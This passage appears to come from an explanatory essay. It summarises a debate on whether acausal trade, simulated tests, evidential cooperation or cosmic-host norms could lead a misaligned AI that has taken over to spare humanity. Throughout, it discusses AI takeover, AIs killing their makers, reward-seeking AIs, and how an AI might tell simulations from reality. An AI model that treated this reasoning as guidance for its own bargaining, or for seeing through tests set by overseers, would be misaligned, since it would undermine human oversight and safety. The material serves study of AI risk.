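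Such an AI might still accept a similar bargain before it takes over, when it doesn't know whether it will win and the people who might stop it are real. If they would give a defeated AI ten planets on condition that it would have spared them if it had won, it has an ordinary reason to bind itself to sparing them, much as the hitchhiker would if he could. The people would need to check that it had done so, either by reading its code or by predicting it well. This requires no other worlds or updateless reasoning, but the AI must reveal, or at least not hide, that it might try to take over. Once it has won without binding itself, it is too late to make the deal.

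Dai's support for updateless decision theory has weakened. He still thinks it is better than any other specific theory he knows, but it has many open problems and somebody may find a replacement. He said that if he follows it in the future, it will be because it seems right then, not because he committed to it earlier. He is even more opposed to building it into AIs, because if the theory's own standards favor keeping it, as its supporters hope, an AI that started with it would never give it up, even if the theory were wrong.

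### Choosing as evidence of what others choose

Another motive for paying doesn't require predicting a particular partner. Suppose two copies of a program run on separate computers, and each can press a button that costs it $1 and gives the other copy $10. Neither can influence the other's choice. But because they are the same program, a copy that presses the button can be almost certain that the other does too, while a copy that doesn't press it can expect to receive nothing.

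In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld applied this reasoning to a very large universe and called it multiverse-wide superrationality. People now usually call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. Such a universe should contain many beings that reason alike but want different things. If one of them gives some weight to what the others want, that is evidence that the others do the same for it. When they all do this, they do better on average than if each pursued only its own aims.

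This gives survivors a reason to pay that remains once they are safe. Suppose they care what happens in places they can never reach, including whether people like them are dying there. By helping distant strangers, they gain evidence that distant strangers are helping the people they care about. For a misaligned AI, sparing its makers would be evidence that civilizations elsewhere are making paperclips, or doing whatever else such AIs tend to want.

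The budget condition determines how strong that evidence must be. Suppose an AI's decision to spare its makers raises by *d* its estimate of the share of successful civilizations that spend *f* of their resources on the AIs' goals, and that all the AIs in its position decide as it does. They lose *c*(1 − *p*) in total and gain *dfp*, so the civilizations must spend 1/*d* times as much as in an ordinary trade. If *p* is one half and *c* is one part in 100 million, they must spend one part in a million of their resources when *d* is 1%, and 1% when *d* is one in a million.

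Nobody knows how large *d* would be. The argument for cooperating is the same whatever one wants, so an AI and a civilization that think it through might reach the same answer. But evolved species' minds probably differ much less from one another than from a misaligned AI's. The situations differ too, because only the AI has helpless makers in its power. An AI might therefore take its choice as strong evidence of what other misaligned AIs will choose, but as almost no evidence of what anyone who values human lives will choose. It would then cooperate with the other AIs, and humans would gain nothing.

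The AI must also care about places beyond its reach, and it must not already know what distant civilizations do. Someone who acts on evidence in this way can't treat a choice as evidence about something already known, which is why an agent following evidential decision theory refuses to pay Omega. An AI that had worked out what those civilizations do would have no reason left to spare anyone. And if no other civilization exists, the AI's choice can't be evidence about what one would do.

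If humanity loses control and doesn't survive to a substantial extent in some way that takes fewer resources, Faville roughly estimates a chance of about 30% that some kind of insurance trade saves it, another 15% for evidential cooperation, and 10% for schemes that resemble it less closely.

### Norms of a cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that powerful civilizations might share rules instead of making separate deals. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host may not directly control every region of the cosmos, but it can decide what to do in the regions it controls based on how it expects beings elsewhere to behave. If those beings care about what happens in the host's regions, they have a reason to behave as it wishes.

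That amounts to acausal trade, but norms could extend its reach. One member of the host may want an AI to behave well mainly because another member will predict the AI's behaviour and respond to it. Civilizations with quite different aims could therefore uphold a common rule, and an AI that broke it would lose the cooperation of all of them, including those that didn't care about its victims. A surviving civilization might then pay because members in good standing are expected to.

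To comply, the AI must be able to work out the norms, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better at this than humans. It also needs a reason to obey them. Bostrom distinguishes moral reasons from prudential ones, which appeal to an agent's own interests. A paperclip maximizer would respond only to prudential reasons. He warns that some of these may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed mind no longer has, which is another form of the smoker's problem. People behind a veil of ignorance, for example, favour fairer rules than they do once they know their own position.

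It is also unclear whether the norms would protect humans. The host might care about the welfare of beings in regions it doesn't control. But Bostrom is mainly warning AI developers not to insist that human norms prevail, and he considers the possibility that most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their makers' intentions. If such AIs nearly always end up with the same goal, the host might welcome another one. If they end up with competing goals and a limitless appetite for resources, the host might prefer humans to solve alignment, because human wishes are easier to satisfy. Neither preference amounts to a rule against an AI killing its makers after a takeover.

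A cosmic host could exist without many-worlds, which Bostrom thinks may not even change how much cosmic host to expect. An infinite universe or an inflationary multiverse would also suffice. In a finite universe with no other civilization, the remaining candidates on his list are simulators, gods and superintelligences that humans build, which could include the AI that had just taken over.

### An AI that wants reward

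All these motives work best on an AI that wants something to happen in the world, no matter where. But developers reward AIs for answers that score well, so training may produce an AI that wants the reward itself. Bostrom makes a relevant point in his essay when he discusses what the host would want. If existing superintelligences each want high reward for themselves, they gain little when humans build another AI that also wants high reward for itself. Similarly, a reward-seeking AI on Earth gains nothing when a distant civilization rewards another AI, however similar the two may be.

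Such an AI would not respond to payment in a world it can never reach, whether the payer was a duplicate Earth, an alien or a civilization that might have existed. Evidential cooperation would fail for the same reason. The AI would respond only if its idea of reward included rewards to other copies of itself, or if it thought the payer could reach it directly.

Matolcsi's simulations are meant to provide that second possibility. An AI that may be in a simulation has to predict what the people running it would reward, but it doesn't have to share human values or accept any unusual decision theory. Matolcsi points out that the AI already solved a similar problem in training, when it learned to predict which answers people would approve of. This version would be harder because the AI has never met these people, but its training data may include their descriptions of what they want.

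Soares thinks a sane AI of this kind would refuse. If it cares only about its own experiences, the simulators have created situations it would rather not be in, which they would have had no reason to do if they had expected it to ignore them. He considers this a threat in the technical sense, and thinks good reasoners disregard threats. Matolcsi disagrees that it is a threat, because he intends every simulated AI to be glad it exists, including those that refuse to cooperate.

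Both of them are describing an AI that has thought the matter through. Matolcsi thinks it quite plausible that the first AI to take over won't have done so. It might decide that simulations and acausal trade aren't real because it can't see them, and kill everyone. In his post he guessed that an AI so dismissive of abstract argument would struggle to take over the world, but he also noted that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously. One reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that an AI that accepts offers from beings it has never met is easy to exploit, so others would take advantage of it long before it could take over.

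## How distant payers work out whom to pay, and what rival bidders offer

A civilization that is willing to save strangers can still waste its galaxies by making paperclips for an AI that wants staples, or by paying to save a civilization that never existed. Aliens who meet an AI can ask it what it wants, but a distant payer has to guess. It can imagine countless lost civilizations and AI goals that fit everything it knows, though few of them may be real.

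Soares first raised the problem about goals, in a comment that Matolcsi answers in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose 1% of humanity's branches survive. Soares wrote that the other 99% would be split among many goals. Perhaps 1% make paperclips, another 1% make giant gold obelisks, and so on, and the survivors can't easily tell what killed the others. He later added that survivors would have trouble telling civilizations that existed and died from civilizations that never existed.

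### Gas in a box

Soares explained the second difficulty with an analogy. Someone squeezes a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 molecules, into the corner of a box and then lets it spread out for 13 billion years. You know the size of the box and can measure the pressure and temperature, so you can easily describe an arrangement of molecules that fits. But if you ran time backwards, the real arrangement would return to the corner, and yours almost certainly wouldn't. If the corner was an eighth of the box, the chance that a random guess would return there is about 1 in 2^(1.8 × 10^24).

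A payer that tries to reconstruct lost civilizations has a similar problem. It can invent a species with believable politics and a believable AI, but the laws of physics may give that history hardly any weight. Any resources the payer devotes to that AI's goals are then wasted.

Soares measures the waste in bits of excess uncertainty, each of which halves what the payers can buy. With one bit, only half of their spending goes to AIs that exist, and with ten bits, only one part in 1,024 does. His best guess is that survivors who spent whole stars' worth of resources on the problem would still have more than 50 bits left, and he thinks 1,000 bits is quite possible.

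He combined the 50 bits with a case in which one in a billion of humanity's branches survives. That adds about 30 bits, for a total of 80. To give each lost world the equivalent of one star, a survivor would need 2^80 stars, or about 1.2 × 10^24. It can reach only about 2 × 10^21, so even if it gave away everything, each lost world would get the equivalent of about a six-hundredth of a star.

The 50 bits alone would make the trade fail. Even if half of all civilizations survived and gave away everything they owned, each AI would receive about one part in 10^15 of a universe. The lowest estimate of what an AI loses by sparing humans is about a thousand times that.

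The table shows how many bits of excess uncertainty the payers can tolerate if they spend one part in 10 million of their resources, the budget Greenblatt suggested.

| Payers' share of the weight | AI loses 1 in 100 million | AI loses 1 in a billion | AI loses 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3 | about 7 | about 17 |
| 1% | cannot pay at all | 0 | about 10 |
| 0.1% | cannot pay at all | cannot pay at all | about 7 |

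### Drawing partners by lot

A commenter called quetzal_rainbow made a simpler version of the objection. If it takes 100 bits to describe what a misaligned AI from Earth wants, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible AIs. (The comment gives 10^33, which is too high.) Paying each of them ten planets would take about ten times as much matter as the observable universe contains.

Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to pay all the AIs. Each can use a "quantum wheel" to pick one AI at random and trade only with that one. An AI whose goal occurs in one lost world out of 2^100 then receives payment from one successful civilization out of 2^100. Both fractions are tiny, but only their ratio matters. To spin the wheel fairly, the payers could simulate how such AIs come about and see what goals they end up with.

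The budget condition shows why this works. Let *w* be the share of lost worlds, by weight, in which the AI has a particular goal, and let *q* be the share of the payers' spending that goes to that goal. AIs with the goal gain enough from sparing their makers if

*fpq* ≥ *c*(1 − *p*)*w*.

If the payers draw goals at their true frequencies, *q* equals *w*, so the two cancel and leave the original condition. In Soares's example, each survivor has 99 lost worlds to pay for, each with an AI that has a different goal. The survivor can draw one of the 99 goals and devote to it 99 times the resources an AI gives up by sparing humanity. On average, every AI gets back what it gave up, as it would if all 99 had wanted paperclips.

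So a variety of goals needn't make the trade more expensive, but mistakes about their frequencies do. If *q* is a thousandth of *w* for some goal, AIs with that goal will refuse unless *f* is a thousand times larger.

Another commenter, avturchin, applied the same idea to people. If you try to resurrect someone by creating a random file, you will almost certainly create the wrong person. But if enough copies of you in other branches do the same, one of them will probably create the right person, and the person you create may be someone another copy wanted. In the same way, a payer's wrong model of our AI may be a correct model of another civilization's AI. This answers Soares only if such civilizations exist at about the frequency the payer assumed.

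If many-worlds is false but space is infinite, payers can roll ordinary dice instead of spinning a quantum wheel. With infinitely many payers, every goal will come up in proportion to its odds. A finite universe may have too few payers for this. Suppose there are 2^100 equally common goals, one civilization in each region the size of the observable universe, and a success rate of 0.1%. For each goal to have one payer on average, space would have to be about 110 billion times as wide as the part we can see. That is far less than the distance to a duplicate Earth, but far more than an insurance pool needs to contain some survivors.

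In a smaller universe, an AI with a rare goal could be fairly sure that no distant payer had drawn its goal. An updateless AI would still accept, because the bargain looked good for every goal before anyone knew which AIs would exist. Matolcsi suggested that people who reject the multiverse should think about his simulations instead of acausal trade. He thought a variety of goals would be no problem in the simulations, because each simulated AI receives whatever it wants.

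### Two AIs, one of them simulated

Matolcsi illustrated this with a universe that contains only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One of the two is real, and aliens in another galaxy are simulating the other. God tells both AIs all of this, but not which of them is real. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it gets ten real ones. If the real AI gives one up, it gets nothing in return. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. The aliens therefore influence the real AI without knowing that it exists or what it wants.

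Soares thought the trick was having God say that there were two AIs of comparable weight. In practice, an AI has to work that out for itself. If the simulators' guesses about which worlds exist are spread over 2^*N* possibilities, the chance that they chose to simulate this AI's world is only one in 2^*N*. Unless they ran a comparable number of simulations, the AI should be almost certain that it is real, and they don't have enough planets to give ten to each of that many AIs.

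Matolcsi answered that the AI is as uncertain as the simulators about which worlds physics tends to produce, so its own world should surprise it equally whether that world is real or simulated.

In his example, half of all civilizations align their AI, and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. A young AI knows this, and knows that its makers haven't yet left their home planet. For every two civilizations, one fails and produces a real AI in this position, while the other succeeds and simulates two. Two out of three such AIs are therefore simulated, so the young AI should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is simulated. At those odds, it should give up one planet for a chance of getting ten.

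The AI then learns, for example, that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. If it can't tell which of these facts are more likely in real worlds than in simulations, it has no reason to change its estimate of two-thirds, even though some of them may be very unlikely in a real world.

The example assumes a high success rate. If only 1% of civilizations succeeded and each ran two simulations, the chance of being simulated would fall to about 2%, and ten planets would no longer be enough. The payers would have to run more simulations or offer more in each, so Matolcsi's argument still needs enough civilizations to survive.

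### The argument from description length

The commenter dxu objected that an ideal reasoner wouldn't stay at two-thirds. In Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for learning from evidence, each explanation of what one sees is a computer program, and every extra bit of length halves its probability. A program for a real AI specifies the laws of physics and then the AI's place in the resulting world. A program for a simulated AI has to specify the laws of physics, the place of the simulators' civilization in the resulting world, and then the right simulation inside that civilization. That makes it longer, so the AI should consider itself much more likely to be real.

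There may be many more programs for simulated AIs, which could make up for their length. But dxu thought this wouldn't help, because simulations happen much later, when there are exponentially more branches to search, and most of those branches contain nobody running this particular simulation.

Matolcsi thought it took equally long descriptions to pick out a real AI on Earth and a simulated one. Each description has to specify a branch, a planet, and the AI's time and place. For the simulated AI, the planet is the one where the server stands, and the time and place are those in the simulated world. If the server made a difference, the payers could instead let life evolve under observation on a real planet, and nothing about the laws of physics would favour Earth over that planet.

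Soares replied that this would be right if the payers had only one simulation to choose from. Because they have 2^*N*, specifying their choice takes *N* more bits. Using real planets wouldn't help either. You can start your model of the gas ten minutes earlier, when it was slightly more compressed, but the arrangement will still almost certainly be wrong. He thought the payers would have to start more or less from the Big Bang to get the frequencies right.

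Soares admitted that his argument had a weak step. A mind can't calculate the whole history of the universe to check that its world follows from the Big Bang. It assumes so because that would be by far the simplest explanation. Imaginary AIs in worlds that physics never produces would make the same assumption and be wrong. His only defence was that those AIs don't exist. He called this an inelegant hack and said that, as far as he knew, nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason.

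### How the dispute ended

Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer Soares a $100 bet, with judges they both trusted to decide who was right. Soares accepted, but Matolcsi convinced him on two points while they were working out the terms in private, so the bet never took place.

Soares withdrew his claim that the payers could not concentrate on real AIs, calling his argument for it "straightforwardly incorrect". However uncertain the payers are, their simulations take place in a real and fairly weighty part of the world. They could also sample AI goals without modelling anybody's history, by watching the young species in their own territory, waiting until one is about to launch a misaligned AI, and testing that AI. Its goals would be a fair sample because it comes from the same physics as every other AI.

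He also conceded that the payers don't need to concentrate on real AIs. Even if their guesses are spread very widely, misaligned AIs as a group end up with more if they accept, so each should expect to gain. He said this holds only if the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference between the goals of simulated AIs and those of real ones.

But Soares still thought that the plan amounted to a sale to local aliens. Payers who plan to hide until an AI devotes a star to its makers, and then reward it with two stars, could get the same result by introducing themselves and buying the makers from the AI.

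Matolcsi wanted to keep some simulations anyway. An AI may eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within its reach, and then it can no longer expect to make a sale. But if civilizations are also known to simulate young AIs from scratch, the AI still has a reason to spare its makers.

The concession didn't persuade dxu, who argued that if the payers' guesses are mostly wrong, most of their simulations are of worlds that exist nowhere else. An ideal reasoner in a real world might then correctly conclude that nobody had simulated its world. But dxu acknowledged that this argument relies on a mind that can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, and that simulators who couldn't fool it would lose most of their bargaining power. He considered the point moot, because the simulators could still test the AIs of real aliens.

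### Payers the AI will never meet

Soares's concession supports the distant insurance pool more than his talk of local sales suggests. A surviving civilization far away in an infinite universe can test the AIs that arise near it. If one that wants paperclips spares its makers, the civilization can make paperclips in return, without ever knowing that Earth existed. If enough civilizations do this, they reward each goal about as often as it occurs among AIs in general. An AI on Earth that cares about paperclips everywhere then has a reason to spare humans, even if nobody will ever come to buy them.

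This works only if there are young species to watch. If civilizations are so rare that a payer has no others in its territory, it must go back to simulating them. The payer also has to hide, because an AI that had noticed a powerful civilization nearby would have an obvious reason to behave, and its behaviour would reveal little about what an unobserved AI would do. Soares noted that hiding might take a lot of resources.

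The sample may also be biased. A payer that has filled its region can watch only species that arise after it did, perhaps around older stars or from unusual kinds of life. If their AIs tend to want different things from earlier AIs, the earlier AIs will get less than their share. A tenfold bias takes up a little more than three bits, which only some of the payers in the table have to spare.

Payers who want to save humans in particular can't learn enough from watching aliens. Suppose a planet shared our history until 1900 and its people want to rescue other versions of themselves. They have good records of the world before the split, but must guess what happened on the planets that failed. Their own history is their one real example of how the century after the split can go, and they would need simulations for the rest. In the exchange, only Soares estimated how many bits of error this would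 leave, and he gave his guesses of 50 and 1,000 before his concession.

A young AI might understand which worlds are real much better than the payers do. Matolcsi conceded that this would be a problem, but saw no reason to expect it, since the payers would have the help of mature superintelligences. An older AI might understand this better than a young one, which is one reason he wants the AI to commit itself early.

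### When another bid wins

Even payers who know exactly whom to pay may be outbid. Soares imagined an AI in some other lost world that is willing to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here turns its last planet into staples. That other AI's branch might also have more weight than the bidding humans' branch. He expected many such offers, mostly from bidders who weren't running simulations.

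The commenter artifex0 asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't copy Matolcsi's plan by running simulations that reward young AIs for becoming paperclip maximizers. Lucius Bushnaq had made a similar point about AIs that have already won, in his comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, but the maximizer would also have to offer the AIs inside them more than humans would. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth. An AI that values every planet equally would never give up two planets to gain one, so it would have trouble outbidding those humans.

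This holds only for bidders with no special interest in the Earth or its people. Matolcsi expects few others to have such an interest, because they have nothing here to protect. Greenblatt granted that some aliens might win the bidding by paying a huge share of their resources to use the original humans in a ritual, but he was sceptical.

Most rival offers don't conflict with sparing humanity. An AI with billions of galaxies can make staples in one and still leave the Earth alone. Matolcsi also pointed out that AIs could serve each other's goals more efficiently, perhaps by making objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews, without affecting the deal over Earth. A rival offer displaces the humans' offer only if it needs something the AI would give up by sparing them, such as their planet, their bodies or time.

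Competition can still raise the price. Suppose other bidders would give an AI two planets' worth of what it wants for every planet it owns, and together they would buy everything it has. Whatever it gives up for humans could then have earned it twice as much, so it will want twice the usual payment. If payers hold 1% of the weight and the AI loses one part in a trillion, they could stay within Greenblatt's budget until rivals offered about a thousand planets for one. If it loses one part in a billion, even two-for-one offers would push the payment over that budget.

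Faville expected little conflict between offers. Because humans would accept terms that look terrible if one only adds up resources, the AI profits from the deal and can spend the profit on other trades. Faville thought a better offer could still interfere mainly if it demanded everything the AI has now, without compensating it for the profit it forgoes, or if it required the AI to start at once. The second condition would be a problem for humanity, since an AI that spares its makers loses mostly time. The humans' offer might also be worth less than it seems if it restricts how the AI may use its reward, as Matolcsi's ban on torture does.

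### Crocodiles and coalitions

Some rivals may have much more weight. TsviBT, another commenter, imagined going back to the Triassic period, when relatives of today's crocodiles were common. If they had a 20% chance of producing a civilization that controlled its AI, and humans had only a 0.01% chance of doing the same, the crocodiles would have 2,000 times as much to offer by weight. TsviBT worried that AIs would work out which coalition was dominant and commit to finding out what it wanted.

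Matolcsi doubted that such a civilization would care much about its less intelligent relatives on our Earth. Many people today fear losing to AI and wish somebody had arranged to protect them, and some may live to become payers, whereas crows 50 million years ago had no such fear of primates. The AI can satisfy both the human payers and the crocodiles' descendants if the latter want nothing that conflicts with human survival, but humans probably lose if the descendants want the Earth as a swamp.

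Matolcsi also considered that so many different beings might be simulating the Earth that an AI couldn't tell whom to please. It might then ignore them all, or obey whichever seemed most likely. He thought it quite unlikely that many candidates would be as plausible as a successful humanity. Greenblatt thought the number of candidates doesn't matter if the AI reasons well and values resources roughly linearly, because it can compare the payers' total offer with what it would lose.

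Bidders could also form a coalition. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, a follow-up post from November 2024, describes how all possible simulators would benefit if power went to an AI that worked out the whole range of their values and then served them. Humanity's fate would then depend on how much influence the members who care about humans had in the coalition. A little might be enough, since sparing humanity takes few resources, but another member could still want the Earth for something else.

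### Rescuing people without paying the AI

Survivors could also rescue people without paying the AI. TsviBT proposed that they simulate many possible worlds, using random numbers to cover as many as they can, find humans who are about to die, and take them out of the simulation to let them live. Soares thought distant members of an insurance pool might prefer this, because it saves transaction fees and may be no harder than working out exactly what the AI wants.

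Rescue might also take far fewer resources than payment. Greenblatt estimates that running uploaded minds would take at most 10^-25 of a universe, which is one ten-trillionth of the lowest estimate of an AI's loss. With the same resources, rescuers could therefore tolerate about 43 more bits of error than payers. But his figure leaves out simulating each world up to the moment of rescue, which might take much more.

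TsviBT noted that survivors who plan a rescue might ask even less of the AI and pay it only to kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Like a recreated Earth, this wouldn't satisfy people who want the original humans spared, so some survivors might still pay the AI to spare them. But if most choose rescue, *f* falls, and the AI may no longer receive enough to spare anyone.

Soares suggested that people use their feelings about rescue as a test. If waking up in a distant simulation doesn't seem very real or relevant to you, payments in distant places may not seem very real or relevant to the AI. The AI might also do only as much as the payment covers. If it received a millionth of the price, it could use random numbers to spare humanity in a millionth of the worlds it controlled and kill everyone in the rest.

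### How likely the participants think it is

The participants' own estimates are rough, and each answers a slightly different question.

| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 35% | insurance schemes matter, on his own view of the risk from AI |
| Greenblatt | 20% | insurance schemes matter, on Soares's view of the risk |
| Faville | 30% | humanity survives a misaligned AI to a substantial extent through an insurance trade |
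| Faville | 15% | it survives through something like evidential cooperation |
| Faville | 10% | it survives through similar schemes with larger differences |

Greenblatt called his figures a wild guess. He thinks kindness is more likely than trade to secure human survival, and his estimates apply only if insurance would add more than a little to what kind civilizations already offer. Faville gives 30% on the assumption that humanity doesn't survive to a substantial extent in some cheaper way.

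Matolcsi gave no probability that the trade would work, but he considered his argument a strong case against being more than 80% sure that AI will kill literally everyone. Soares gave no probability either. He asked whether the insurance pool contributes much to what people should expect after a takeover, not whether it has any effect, and he expected other influences to far outweigh it.
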